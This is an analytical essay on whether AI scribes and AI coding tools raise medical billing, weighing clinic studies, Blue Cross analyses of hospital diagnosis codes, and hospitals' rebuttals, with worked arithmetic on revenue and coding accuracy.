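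Revenue can rise without a loss of accuracy. In *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement*, a 2025 preprint about a neonatal intensive care unit, OpenAI's o3-mini chose diagnoses about as accurately as human coders. Its correct diagnoses were projected to bring in $5.71 million a year, 18 percent more than the $4.82 million projected for the human coders.

### An experiment that would separate accuracy from revenue

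The missing experiment would have a model code the same charts with and without payment information. Expert coders would first code the charts without seeing any prices. Since experts often disagree, they would mark each possible code as required by the chart, permitted by it or unsupported. The model would then code every chart under four sets of instructions:

- the coding rules alone
- the rules and a table of what each code pays
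- the rules, the table and a request to raise revenue within the rules
- the rules and a table with the prices shuffled among the codes

A model may have already learned roughly which codes pay well, so withholding the prices does not fully hide them. The shuffled table helps with this problem and would also show why the codes changed. A model responding to the prices would add codes that only the shuffled table made valuable. If any mention of money only made the model read more carefully, it would find more of the required codes whichever table it was given. Dafny's study of Medicare's 1988 price changes used the same logic.

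The main result should be the number of unsupported codes, with missed codes counted separately. If revenue were the measure, correcting under-coding would count as misconduct.

Using the same charts for each set of instructions reduces the number of charts researchers need. Suppose that, in every 100 charts, the price table leads the model to add an unsupported code to 3 that had none and to drop the unsupported code from 1. About 800 charts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If each set of instructions used different charts, and unsupported codes appeared in 4 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other, researchers would need about 1,900 charts per group for the same chance.

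Finding no effect would not rule out a problem in tools that developers train on payments. To test for one, researchers could train one copy of a model to match the experts and another to maximize paid claims, then compare the unsupported codes each assigns to new charts. The copy trained to match experts should resemble some commercial tools, such as Oracle's visit-level tool, which Nassar and colleagues report is in production.

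Testing a scribe requires recordings of visits, because the scribe writes the record that the codes are based on. Experts would have to listen to each visit and check the drafts against it, since an expert who saw only the note might approve a diagnosis that the doctor had only suspected. Vendors are best placed to run this test because they control their scribes' instructions and can remove every mention of billing to see whether the notes change.

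## Do clinicians bill more after they get AI scribes?

Clinicians seem to bill more after they get AI scribes, but by less than vendors advertise. In two studies that compared them with colleagues who had no scribe, the gain was worth about $2,000 to $3,000 a year per clinician at Medicare's prices. At the one health system where the sources of the gain can be separated, about half came from extra visits and half from billing more for each visit. This evidence comes from billing records, which cannot show whether the higher billing codes were correct.

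### Figures from vendors and their customers

Abridge, Riverside Health's AI scribe vendor, reports that Riverside's work RVUs rose 11 percent and its HCC diagnoses per visit rose 14 percent. These figures compare Riverside only with its own past. Riverside began using the scribe in May 2024. Charles Frazier, its chief medical information officer, says in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 has since risen by 4 percentage points and the share at level 5 by 1 point. He says this "more than pays" for the scribe, and that doctors are not seeing more patients.

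The changes in visit levels are too small to explain an 11 percent rise. Medicare assigns 1.30 work RVUs to a level 3 visit (99213), 1.92 to level 4 and 2.80 to level 5. If all the added level 4 and 5 visits would otherwise have been level 3, every 100 visits would gain

4 × 0.62 + 1 × 1.50 ≈ 4 work RVUs.

A hundred visits split evenly between levels 3 and 4 total 161 work RVUs, so the gain is about 2.5 percent. The rest of the 11 percent must have come from something else, such as new patients, emergency visits, procedures, or growth that would have happened without the scribe.

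Frazier attributes the higher billing levels to fuller notes, since a doctor who writes up a visit hours later may forget that the patient's chronic lung disease came up. But a fuller note could also make a passing mention of the disease look like treatment, and so support a level that is too high.

Dai and colleagues cite two more examples. At Texas Oncology, the average number of documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with an ambient scribe. This is evidence of fuller notes but not of higher bills, because an extra diagnosis does not by itself raise the price of a clinic visit. At Northwestern Medicine, clinicians who used the DAX scribe billed more high-level visits on average, according to a report that Northwestern produced with Microsoft, which owns DAX.

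The most widely quoted figure for the revenue gain from an AI scribe is $1,004 per provider per month. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports it as the average at a multihospital system that introduced a scribe in its clinics and emergency departments. Level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7 percent there, and level 5 visits by 5 percent. HIT Consultant identifies the system as McLeod Health and the vendor as Suki. The figure comes from a study of three Suki customers by KLAS Research, a company that rates health care software. All three reported more accurate visit coding and higher monthly revenue, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains*.

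At Medicare's 2026 office prices, a provider would earn an extra $1,004 by billing about 25 visits a month one level higher, or slightly more than one per working day. A busy clinic could plausibly do that. An earlier claim from Suki is harder to believe. Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI* reports that the company credited its scribe with 5 percent more visits, worth $54,000 a year per user. That would require each user to bring in $1.08 million a year. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, would bring in about $600,000 from Medicare if every visit were a 99214.

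According to the same article, MultiCare and Ochsner Health noted increases in billing, while other health systems saw no effect. Vendors have little reason to publicize customers whose billing didn't rise, so published success stories probably overstate the typical gain.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute nevertheless used the $1,004 figure in April 2026 to argue that AI is raising national health spending, and did so again in October, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. Insurers at the institute's January workshop also said that coding intensity rose as soon as providers started using the tools. They may be right, but a figure from one vendor's customer and the recollections of insurers, who pay the bills, are weak evidence for a national claim.

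### Six health systems from 2018 to 2024

Trilliant Health used claims from many insurers to follow six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. It measured the share of clinic visits billed at level 4 or 5:

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
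| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

Trilliant Health puts the increases at roughly 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. Scribes probably caused only a small part of these increases, because hospitals and clinics did not begin buying scribes in large numbers until about 2023, when most of the period was already over.

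The coding rules also changed in 2021. Until then, a new patient's visit had to meet the standard for its billing level on medical history, physical examination and decision-making, while an established patient's visit had to meet only two of the three. Under the new rules, history and examination no longer count toward the level. Levels rose most for new patients' visits, as we would expect from this change.

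The study has no comparison group, but an earlier Trilliant Health analysis provides a rough one. In physician offices nationally, the share of visits billed as 99214 rose 6.5 points, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023. That increase covers level 4 visits alone and a period one year shorter than the study's, and Trilliant Health did not select the offices for using scribes. Much of the increase at the six systems may therefore be part of a national trend.

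Trilliant Health also compared 2021 with 2024, a period throughout which the new rules applied. The share of established patients' visits billed as high-level rose for every group of diagnoses. The increase was about 2 percentage points for ear and skin diseases, but 16 for "factors influencing health status", a category that includes checkups, screening and follow-up care. This comparison avoids the rule change itself, although doctors may have taken a year or two to adapt to it. It still cannot separate the effect of scribes from the effects of other changes during those three years.

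### Comparing clinicians with their colleagues

Colleagues without a scribe at the same institution make a better comparison group because they work under the same coding rules and management. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe.

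The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among clinicians without a scribe from the change among those who got one. The number of visits shows why this matters. Adopters had 28.2 visits a week before scribes arrived at their center and 26.8 afterward, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that scribes reduce visits. But their colleagues' visits fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5. Before rounding, the two changes were −1.47 and −1.83, and the difference between them is

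−1.47 − (−1.83) = +0.36 visits a week.

The full model compares each clinician with their own earlier record and adjusts for month-to-month changes that affected everyone. The estimated gain is 0.49 visits a week, or 1.7 percent.

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the scribe, adopters' numbers would have changed by the same amount as their colleagues' did. The groups can differ at the start because the method subtracts any constant difference. The result is misleading if something else changed for adopters around the time they got the scribe.

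Clinicians at four of the five centers chose whether to have a scribe, which could bias the comparison. A doctor who wants to build up a practice might sign up for a scribe and a coding course in the same month, and the scribe's estimated effect would then include the effect of the course. A doctor close to burnout might instead sign up for a scribe while cutting back on patients, which would make the scribe's effect look smaller than it is.

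Rotenstein and colleagues found that the two groups were mostly not diverging before adoption. They also got similar results when they excluded clinicians who never adopted a scribe and compared adopters only with colleagues who would adopt one later. These checks make it less likely that adopters were simply a different kind of clinician, but they cannot detect a change of plans that coincided with getting the scribe.

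Saving more time with scribes did not always lead to more visits. Primary care clinicians saved the most time of the three specialty groups, about 27 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, but showed no clear increase in visits. Clinicians in medical specialties saved less than half as much time but added 0.67 visits a week.

Only about a third of adopters used the scribe for at least half of their visits. These clinicians added one visit a week, while the rest added 0.2, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The average may therefore understate the effect of regular use, although clinicians who find a scribe productive are also more likely to keep using it.

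### More visits, or more revenue per visit?

Revenue from extra visits means that more patients got care, while higher revenue per visit may mean better records, more complex care or upcoding. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures needed to separate the two at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one of the five centers.

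UCSF began offering AI scribes to its attending physicians in August 2023 and widened access in March 2024. Holmgren and colleagues compared 698 physicians who took up the offer with 867 who did not, using records up to April 2025. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) and had 0.80 more visits a week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra RVUs were worth $3,044 a year per physician.

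UCSF gives these gains as 5.8 percent for RVUs and 2.8 percent for visits. Dividing one by the other gives the change per visit:

1.058 ÷ 1.028 ≈ 1.029

Physicians therefore billed about 2.9 percent more per visit. Roughly half of the $3,044 came from extra visits and half from more RVUs per visit.

The even split is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week, so extra visits could account for almost none of the added revenue or nearly all of it. A separate analysis of 1.2 million visits gives firmer evidence that billing per visit rose. Adopters' visits carried 0.04 more RVUs than expected, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.07, after adjustment for visit length, insurer and earlier illnesses. The true increase may be slightly higher, because the adjustment for earlier illnesses relies on recorded diagnoses, and a scribe may add to those.

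Judging by the percentages, physicians had been billing about 1.1 RVUs per visit, so an increase of 0.04 is nearly 4 percent, reasonably close to 2.9 percent. But 1.1 is far below the 2.85 RVUs of an ordinary level 3 office visit. Either many visits carried few or no RVUs, or the study counted only the RVUs for the physician's work. Depending on which is true, the increase is equivalent to moving 3 to 6 of every 100 visits from level 3 to level 4.

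That is similar to the 5-point change at Riverside and smaller than the 7 to 12 points at Trilliant Health's six systems. Even if every doctor at those six had used a scribe with the same effect as at UCSF, scribes would probably explain only part of the increase in those systems.

Insurers denied claims from adopters no more often than claims from other physicians. UCSF says this suggests that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards, but insurers usually decide on a claim without reading the note. The records also end before several insurers tightened their reviews of high-level visits.

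Rotenstein and colleagues also estimated revenue by multiplying the number of visits billed at each level by Medicare's 2025 prices. They found a gain of $167 a month per adopter (confidence interval $87 to $248), or about $2,000 a year. This estimate supports Holmgren and colleagues' result but is not independent of it, since UCSF supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters.

The $167 is hard to divide between volume and intensity. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about two a month. At $95 each, the 2026 office price of a level 3 visit, they would bring in about $200, which is more than the whole gain and would leave nothing for higher visit levels. But Rotenstein and colleagues report that they held the number of visits constant in all their models except the one for visit volume. If that includes the revenue model, the $167 came entirely from higher levels or a different mix of visits. They mention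 both extra visits and higher levels as possible sources.

These gains are much smaller than the roughly $12,000 a year in the Suki study, partly because academic physicians see fewer patients. An extra 0.04 RVUs per visit is worth about $1.29 at Medicare's 2025 rate. A community doctor with 4,400 visits a year would gain about $5,700 from higher billing per visit alone, nearly half of the Suki figure. Commercial insurers' higher prices and the choice of which customers to study could explain some of the remaining difference.

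### A rollout that doctors did not choose

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, largely avoids the bias that arises when clinicians choose whether to use a scribe. It studies an academic network with six hospitals that gave its physicians access to the AI scribe Abridge in stages. Physicians did not know in advance when they would get access. The researchers compared all physicians who had access, including those who didn't use the scribe, with those still waiting. More than half used it within a month of getting access, and nearly all within fourteen months.

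This is the strongest design so far, as long as the network did not start with practices that were about to grow. The 1,868 physicians showed no sign of diverging before they became eligible. Afterward, each had five to six more appointments, about three more visits at level 4 or 5, and about 35 more work RVUs a month. The paper describes the RVU gain as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15 percent of that average.

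Even 15 percent is far more than the other studies found, and the added clinic visits do not fully explain it. Six extra visits, all at level 5, would add about 17 work RVUs. Raising three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add another 4.5. Even these generous assumptions leave more than a third of the gain unexplained. The rest may have come from procedures or new patients, or the estimate may be too high.

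Aslim and colleagues conclude that the additional high-level visits reflect "care that was actually delivered rather than an increase in coding intensity". They reason that a scribe records a visit more completely, so doctors can now bill correctly for visits they used to under-code. That may be true, but they infer it from how the scribe is meant to work rather than from checking codes against visits. Even if it is true, correcting under-coding also raises coding intensity.

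Their figures are consistent with a simpler explanation, that doctors saw more patients with the usual mix of problems and coded each visit as before. If three of every five or six extra visits were high-level, the high-level share of those visits was 50 to 60 percent. At Trilliant Health's six systems in 2024, the share among established patients was between 53 and 73 percent. An increase in the number of high-level visits does not establish Aslim and colleagues' claim that the high-level share rose.

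### Scribes have to pay for themselves

An AI scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, according to Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota. In January 2026, she and her colleague Paige Nong published an article in *JAMA Health Forum* on the unintended consequences of using scribes for billing. Neprash explains their concerns in *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work.

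One concern is that organizations may press clinicians to see more patients to recover the cost of a scribe. At Medicare's prices, the $167 a month in added revenue that Rotenstein and colleagues found is $133 to $333 less than a scribe costs. A clinic could close that gap each month by billing another three to eight visits one level higher, or by adding two to four level 3 visits. None of the five centers required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe, so the studies do not show what happens when an employer does.

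The gap may be smaller or absent in practice, because commercial insurers often pay more than Medicare and many doctors see more patients than academic physicians do. A scribe that keeps a burned-out doctor from leaving could also save an employer a lot of money. Neprash accepts that lower turnover might reduce health spending, but she thinks the billing tools built into most scribes may increase it.

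Neprash also worries about surprise bills. Most private insurance covers a preventive checkup at no charge to the patient. If the patient mentions a sore knee and the doctor examines it, the doctor may also be able to bill for a problem visit, and the patient may owe part of that. Scribes may make such charges more common, and even an accurate charge could surprise the patient. None of the studies measured what patients paid.

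The sums involved in clinic visits are modest. Holmgren told Healthcare Brew that office billing is "not the moneymaker" for large health systems, which earn much more from hospital stays, complex procedures and expensive drugs. The accounting firm PwC expects the cost of commercially insured care to grow by up to 9 percent in 2027 and names AI documentation and coding tools among the main causes. An increase of about 3 percent in billing per clinic visit, among the minority of clinicians who use these tools, could explain only a small part of that growth. If PwC is right about AI's importance, most of the effect must come from hospital care or from much larger billing increases outside academic centers.

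### The first national study

Nong and Neprash are leading what McDill (2026) describes as the first nationwide study of scribes and spending. They are using Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. They will measure the number of visits, the diagnoses and services billed per visit, the share of high-level visits, and total spending. They will also estimate how much of any increase in spending came from extra visits and how much from more intensive coding. The university scheduled the study to finish in December 2026, and Nong and Neprash do not appear to have published results yet.

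A national study would show whether the findings from academic centers apply to community practices, where doctors see more patients and may feel more pressure to recover the cost of a scribe. It may find a smaller average effect because Medicare claims do not record whether a clinician used a scribe. A comparison based on when a health system adopted one would include clinicians who never used it. At UCSF, about 45 percent of the physicians in the study started using the scribe. If their billing per visit rose by 2.9 percent and nobody else's changed, the average across all physicians would rise by 1.3 percent.

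Health systems could get a clearer answer by randomizing the order in which clinicians receive scribes. Holmgren and colleagues recommend randomization or other natural experiments, and a system with a waiting list could randomize with little extra effort. Differences between clinicians who opt in and those who don't would no longer skew the comparison, and the system would know exactly who had a scribe and when.

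Neither approach would show whether the higher codes were correct. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy and noted that some vendors may not keep the recordings needed to check it.

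## Are the extra diagnoses on hospital bills real?

In the earlier examples, one anemia code added about $2,217 to a hospital stay, as much as billing 55 clinic visits one level higher. The national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which cover about one in three Americans, published two analyses of such codes in 2026. It concluded that hospitals were adding them without giving patients more care, and that AI was probably responsible. Hospitals say the diagnoses are real. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute, because refusing to pay for these codes would save insurers money at the hospitals' expense.

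### The rise in complex stays

Wennberg and colleagues wrote the March analysis, using claims for commercially insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. They kept only DRGs that come in severity tiers and called a stay complex if its tier required a CC or an MCC. They then separated the tenth of hospitals where the complex share had grown most from the rest:

| Share of stays coded as complex | Spring 2022 | Late 2023 | Early 2025 |
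|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth | 46.8% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Other hospitals | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

Wennberg and colleagues write that the fastest-growing hospitals drove much of the overall increase. If all the hospitals were about the same size, the fastest-growing tenth would account for only about a quarter of the increase. That tenth would need to treat nearly a quarter of all patients to account for half.

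To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues worked out what the stays of 2024 and 2025 would have cost if the complex share had remained at its 2022–2023 level. In simplified form,

extra cost = number of stays × rise in the complex share × price gap between tiers.

If the share of stays billed as complex rises by 5 percentage points across 10,000 stays, and each complex stay is priced $8,000 higher, the extra cost is $4 million. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that, or 1.8 percentage points, to coding. The unexplained increase that Crespin and colleagues found was about as large, but it took eight years and remained after they adjusted for changes in the patients. Wennberg and colleagues describe no such adjustment, and their method counts every additional complex stay as a change in coding, even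 if the patient was sicker.

Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a public summary of the research, estimates that about $663 million in inpatient costs and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient costs may be tied to AI.

### Anemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues checked whether treatment had increased along with the use of D62, the code for anemia caused by blood loss, in women who had just given birth. The hip fracture example involved the same code. Doctors often treat severe cases of this anemia with a blood transfusion, which claims record reliably.

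Between spring 2022 and early 2025, the share of maternity stays with the anemia code rose from 6.8 to 9.3 percent, while the share with a transfusion rose from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Wennberg and colleagues then separated the hospitals where the anemia share had grown by more than 30 percent:

| | Anemia code, 2022 | Anemia code, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with growth above 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
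| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

These figures match the overall rates if the high-growth hospitals handled about 28 percent of the births. Those hospitals would then account for roughly 90 percent of the national increase.

Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as flat, but the rate at the high-growth hospitals rose by half, so some patients there may have been sicker. The anemia rate tripled, though, so most of the change is still unexplained. Even if every woman who had a transfusion in early 2025 also had the anemia code, at least 11.1 percent of maternity patients had the code and no transfusion.

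The high-growth hospitals had also started at about half the rate of the others, which suggests they had been under-coding. If 8.2 percent is roughly the correct rate, catching up explains 4.2 points of their 8.3-point rise. The remaining 4.1 points took them well past the other hospitals.

One Blue Cross insurer went further and read the charts at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of maternity stays there with the anemia code had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria.

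If the audited charts were typical of that system, fewer than 4.7 percent of its maternity patients had both the code and anemia that met the criteria, and at least 18.8 percent had the code without meeting the criteria. This is the best evidence in either analysis that hospitals billed for unsupported diagnoses. But the insurer did not report how many charts it read, how it selected them or which criteria it used. Reviewers working for the hospital might also have accepted more of the diagnoses. The error rate at an ordinary hospital is probably much lower, since the insurer chose this system for its extreme numbers.

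Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the extra anemia codes cost $22 million over the period they studied, while the association gives the same sum for a single year. The association also reports that the anemia rate at high-growth hospitals rose from 3 to 15 percent, rather than from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, and does not explain the difference. The $22 million is about 3 percent of the $663 million inpatient estimate, and Wennberg and colleagues published no comparison of diagnoses with treatment for the other 97 percent.

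### The September analysis

The association's September analysis covers nine more months, through the end of 2025. Insurers and providers in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group had agreed that coding intensity rose, particularly in 2025, but Axios reported there was no good data yet for that year.

*AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the share of hospital stays billed as medically complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more intensive billing cost Blue Cross insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses. That is less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people these insurers cover.

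The complex shares are much lower than those in the March analysis, presumably because the association counted different stays. The two analyses overlap in time and draw on the same group of insurers, so their cost figures should not be added together, and the September result does not independently confirm the March one.

The main clinical example this time was major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage among these patients rose 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not. The size of these changes is hard to judge without the starting rates. A 55 percent increase could mean going from 2 to 3.1 percent of patients or from 20 to 31 percent.

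The flat transfusion rate is also no reason to doubt the diagnoses of a blocked intestine or excess acid, because transfusions treat only the anemia. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that treatment of bowel surgery patients had not increased with their coded complexity, but transfusion is the only treatment that Niasse and Wilkins mention.

### Was AI the cause?

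Luke Chalker, a co-author of the September analysis, said the mismatch suggests that "AI is identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients". To support that claim, the association would need to compare hospitals that use coding AI with hospitals that don't. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their codes grew, and DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) notes that the researchers did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. News accounts of the September analysis don't mention any measure of AI use at individual hospitals either.

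The association looked at some hospitals that had publicly disclosed their use of AI or whose vendors had disclosed it. After one of these hospitals announced its switch to AI, its complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the state. The association does not say how many adopters it examined or how typical this one was. It also reports that some other hospitals followed "the same patterns" as known adopters, but hiring more coders or a consultant could produce those patterns too.

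Consultants may well have contributed to the anemia codes. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, Cheryl Ericson, who works on clinical documentation for the consulting company Brundage Group, criticizes the insurers' research. But she agrees that some consulting companies have stretched the definition of this kind of anemia, and that some hospitals may report it too often.

The timing also weakens the case against AI. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline from before hospitals used much AI, but more than half of the increase at the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals had happened by the end of 2023. Their complex share rose by about 1.2 points a quarter until then and 1.1 points a quarter afterward. If AI had caused most of the increase, the pace should have picked up as more hospitals adopted it. A few early adopters could have raised their codes sooner,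 but Wennberg and colleagues do not show that the fastest-growing hospitals were early adopters.

Another problem with selecting hospitals for their growth is that some will have grown by chance. This is more likely in small hospitals, where the share of complex stays varies more, and the March analysis includes hospitals with as few as 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter. If half the stays in a hospital that small were complex on average, chance alone would raise the share by 14 percentage points or more between the first and last quarters about one time in ten.

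Chance probably explains only part of the increase, though. The share climbed steadily from 47.9 percent in the second quarter of the data to 58.4 percent in the next-to-last. If Wennberg and colleagues picked hospitals by comparing the first and last quarters, luck would mostly lower the first figure and raise the last, with little effect on the quarters in between. Better coding at hospitals that had started behind could also explain the steady climb. But the fastest-growing tenth overtook the others in late 2023 and was 4.4 points ahead by early 2025, so catching up explains the whole rise only if the other hospitals were still under-coding.

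Vendors' advertising is better evidence that coding AI can raise hospital bills. Wennberg and colleagues list case studies from SmarterDx, whose software checks records for missed diagnoses before the hospital sends its bill. The company reports $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. If moving a stay into a higher tier adds $2,217, the Arkansas hospital would have to move about 2,400 stays a year to gain that much. These claims may be exaggerated, but a vendor that advertises extra revenue can hardly deny that its product is meant to raise bills.

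Hashmi told reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding" in the increase (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*), but she thinks upcoding with the help of technology is more likely. Wennberg and colleagues were more cautious and said they were not judging clinical appropriateness or hospitals' intentions.

### What a missing transfusion can show

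The insurers' argument rests on discordance, a rise in coded severity without the treatment that such severity would normally bring. Discordance is good evidence that patients did not simply become much sicker, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses are false.

Transfusion is a treatment for severe anemia, and many women have a milder form. Shawn Stack, an analyst at HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, says in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often manage anemia after childbirth with iron, other medication or observation, and that "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis". He is right about the medicine, because a patient can meet the criteria for anemia without needing a transfusion, although the association describes the code as a sign of severe blood loss.

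The coding rules do not require one either. Ericson explains that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it led to any of the following:

- a clinical evaluation
- treatment
- a diagnostic procedure
- a longer stay
- more nursing care or monitoring

She suggests that drugs given to stop bleeding after a birth can also be evidence that staff treated the anemia. That seems too generous, since many women routinely receive these drugs to prevent bleeding. In her own practice, she would not ask a doctor to consider the diagnosis if staff had only done routine blood counts, though the rules might allow it.

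The higher payment for some secondary diagnoses is meant to cover extra care. Ericson corrects the association's claim that each secondary diagnosis lets a hospital bill more, noting that only about a quarter of diagnosis codes count as a complication or comorbidity (CC) or a major one (MCC). She describes a CC as a condition expected to lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75 percent of patients. Mild anemia might therefore justify a code without requiring that extra care. Wennberg and colleagues do not report lengths of stay, which could reveal extra care even in women who had no transfusion.

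A more basic problem with looking for a rise in treatment is that hospitals may already have been treating the conditions they failed to code. Suppose that in 2022 a hospital gave a woman iron and monitored her closely but forgot to code her anemia. In 2025 it gives a similar patient the same care, and an AI tool adds the code. Coded severity has risen and treatment hasn't changed, just as if the tool had invented the diagnosis. Hospitals that correct under-coding should therefore show discordance too.

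The high-growth hospitals gave too few transfusions for most of their added diagnoses to be severe, transfused cases that they used to miss. Nearly all of the added diagnoses must either reflect milder anemia or be unsupported. Hospital claims do not reliably show the iron tablets or extra monitoring that would help tell these apart.

### Sicker patients, or fewer simple ones

Hospitals dispute the September findings (WBAP, *Blue Cross Says AI-Enabled Hospital Coding Added $942 Million In Costs*, 2026). The AHA, their trade association, had already argued in August that hospital patients are sicker because the population is aging, chronic disease is spreading, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics.

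The move to outpatient care could explain a good deal of the overall rise. Suppose 37 of every 100 hospital stays are complex and 63 are simple. If between seven and eight of the simple cases move to outpatient care, the complex share rises to 40 percent, which matches the September increase, even though no patient is sicker and no coder has changed anything. Total hospital spending might even fall, but the March formula would still record an extra cost because it compares the new mix of stays with the old one.

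This explanation works poorly for births, most of which still take place in hospitals. Aging and chronic disease could make some mothers more prone to anemia, but those changes should have affected births at most hospitals, and the anemia rate at hospitals without rapid growth rose by only 0.3 points in three years. Ericson also suggests that national safety measures made staff more alert to bleeding after childbirth. That might have led some hospitals to correct their low rates, but it does not explain why rates in the high-growth group rose so far above the others.

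AHA also cites an increase of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays. It rises when patients are sicker, but also when coders add a CC to the same patients' claims, so it can't show how much of the increase came from coding.

Jennifer Holloman, AHA's director of health IT policy, told DHInsights that recent changes to visit coding may have affected the results. Those changes matter for the outpatient estimate but don't explain the anemia codes, because the level of a clinic visit doesn't affect a hospital stay's DRG.

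The AHA is more convincing when it complains that some insurers describe their members as sicker if that raises the payments they receive, then question hospitals that report the same thing. Insurers have profited from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, but that doesn't make the hospitals' anemia codes correct.

Vendors say their coding tools make up for years of incomplete documentation and that the real problem is the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Both points may be true of some diagnoses, so it matters what kind of diagnosis a tool adds.

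### Three kinds of added diagnosis

An added diagnosis can be unsupported, true but trivial for the patient's care, or true and previously missed. For anemia after childbirth, they might look like this:

| Kind | What the chart shows | Did the patient need extra care? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Her hemoglobin barely fell | No |
| True but trivial | She met the criteria for mild anemia, and staff did only routine checks | No |
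| True and previously missed | She met the criteria and received iron and closer monitoring, which the hospital used to leave off its bills | Yes, but she would have received it before the tool arrived too |

A hospital should be paid for care even if somebody forgot to write down the reason for it, but an insurer should not have to pay for an unsupported diagnosis. Diagnoses that are true but trivial are harder to judge. The hospital can say it described the patient accurately, and the insurer can answer that the higher price was meant for patients who needed more care. Vendors have a fair point about the billing system, since a DRG pays the same for mild and severe anemia when both have the same code. But their products also search for the codes that the system pays more for.

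Whether a diagnosis is trivial or unsupported depends on the criteria used. If an insurer requires a larger drop in hemoglobin than the hospital does, the hospital will count a woman with mild anemia as a true case and the insurer will count her diagnosis as an error. Without the criteria, readers cannot tell how many of the failed cases in the Blue Cross audit were like this.

Insurers also allege that hospitals add much more serious diagnoses without good reason. Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, told an investor conference that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Daily Herald's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*, which reported her remarks, includes no figures or chart reviews from her to support them.

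### How one tool can be both right and wrong

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 maternity patients, of whom 100 have anemia that meets the criteria. Its coders, working by hand, code 70 of them and make no false diagnoses. The hospital then buys a coding tool with 95 percent sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, and 98 percent specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves uncoded. If staff accept everything the tool proposes, the hospital codes:

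- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true cases
- 0.02 × 900 = 18 false cases

The share of patients with an anemia code rises from 7.0 to 11.3 percent. Assuming the tool finds the 70 patients coders had already found, it adds 43 codes, 25 right and 18 wrong. If each added code raises the payment by $2,217, as in the hip fracture example, the insurer would pay about $95,000 more, including about $40,000 for false diagnoses.

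Now suppose that the transfusion rate was 10 in 1,000 patients both before and after the hospital bought the tool. The insurer would see anemia codes rise by more than half while transfusions stayed at 1 percent. It might conclude that the 43 new codes were false, because claims alone cannot show that 25 of them are correct.

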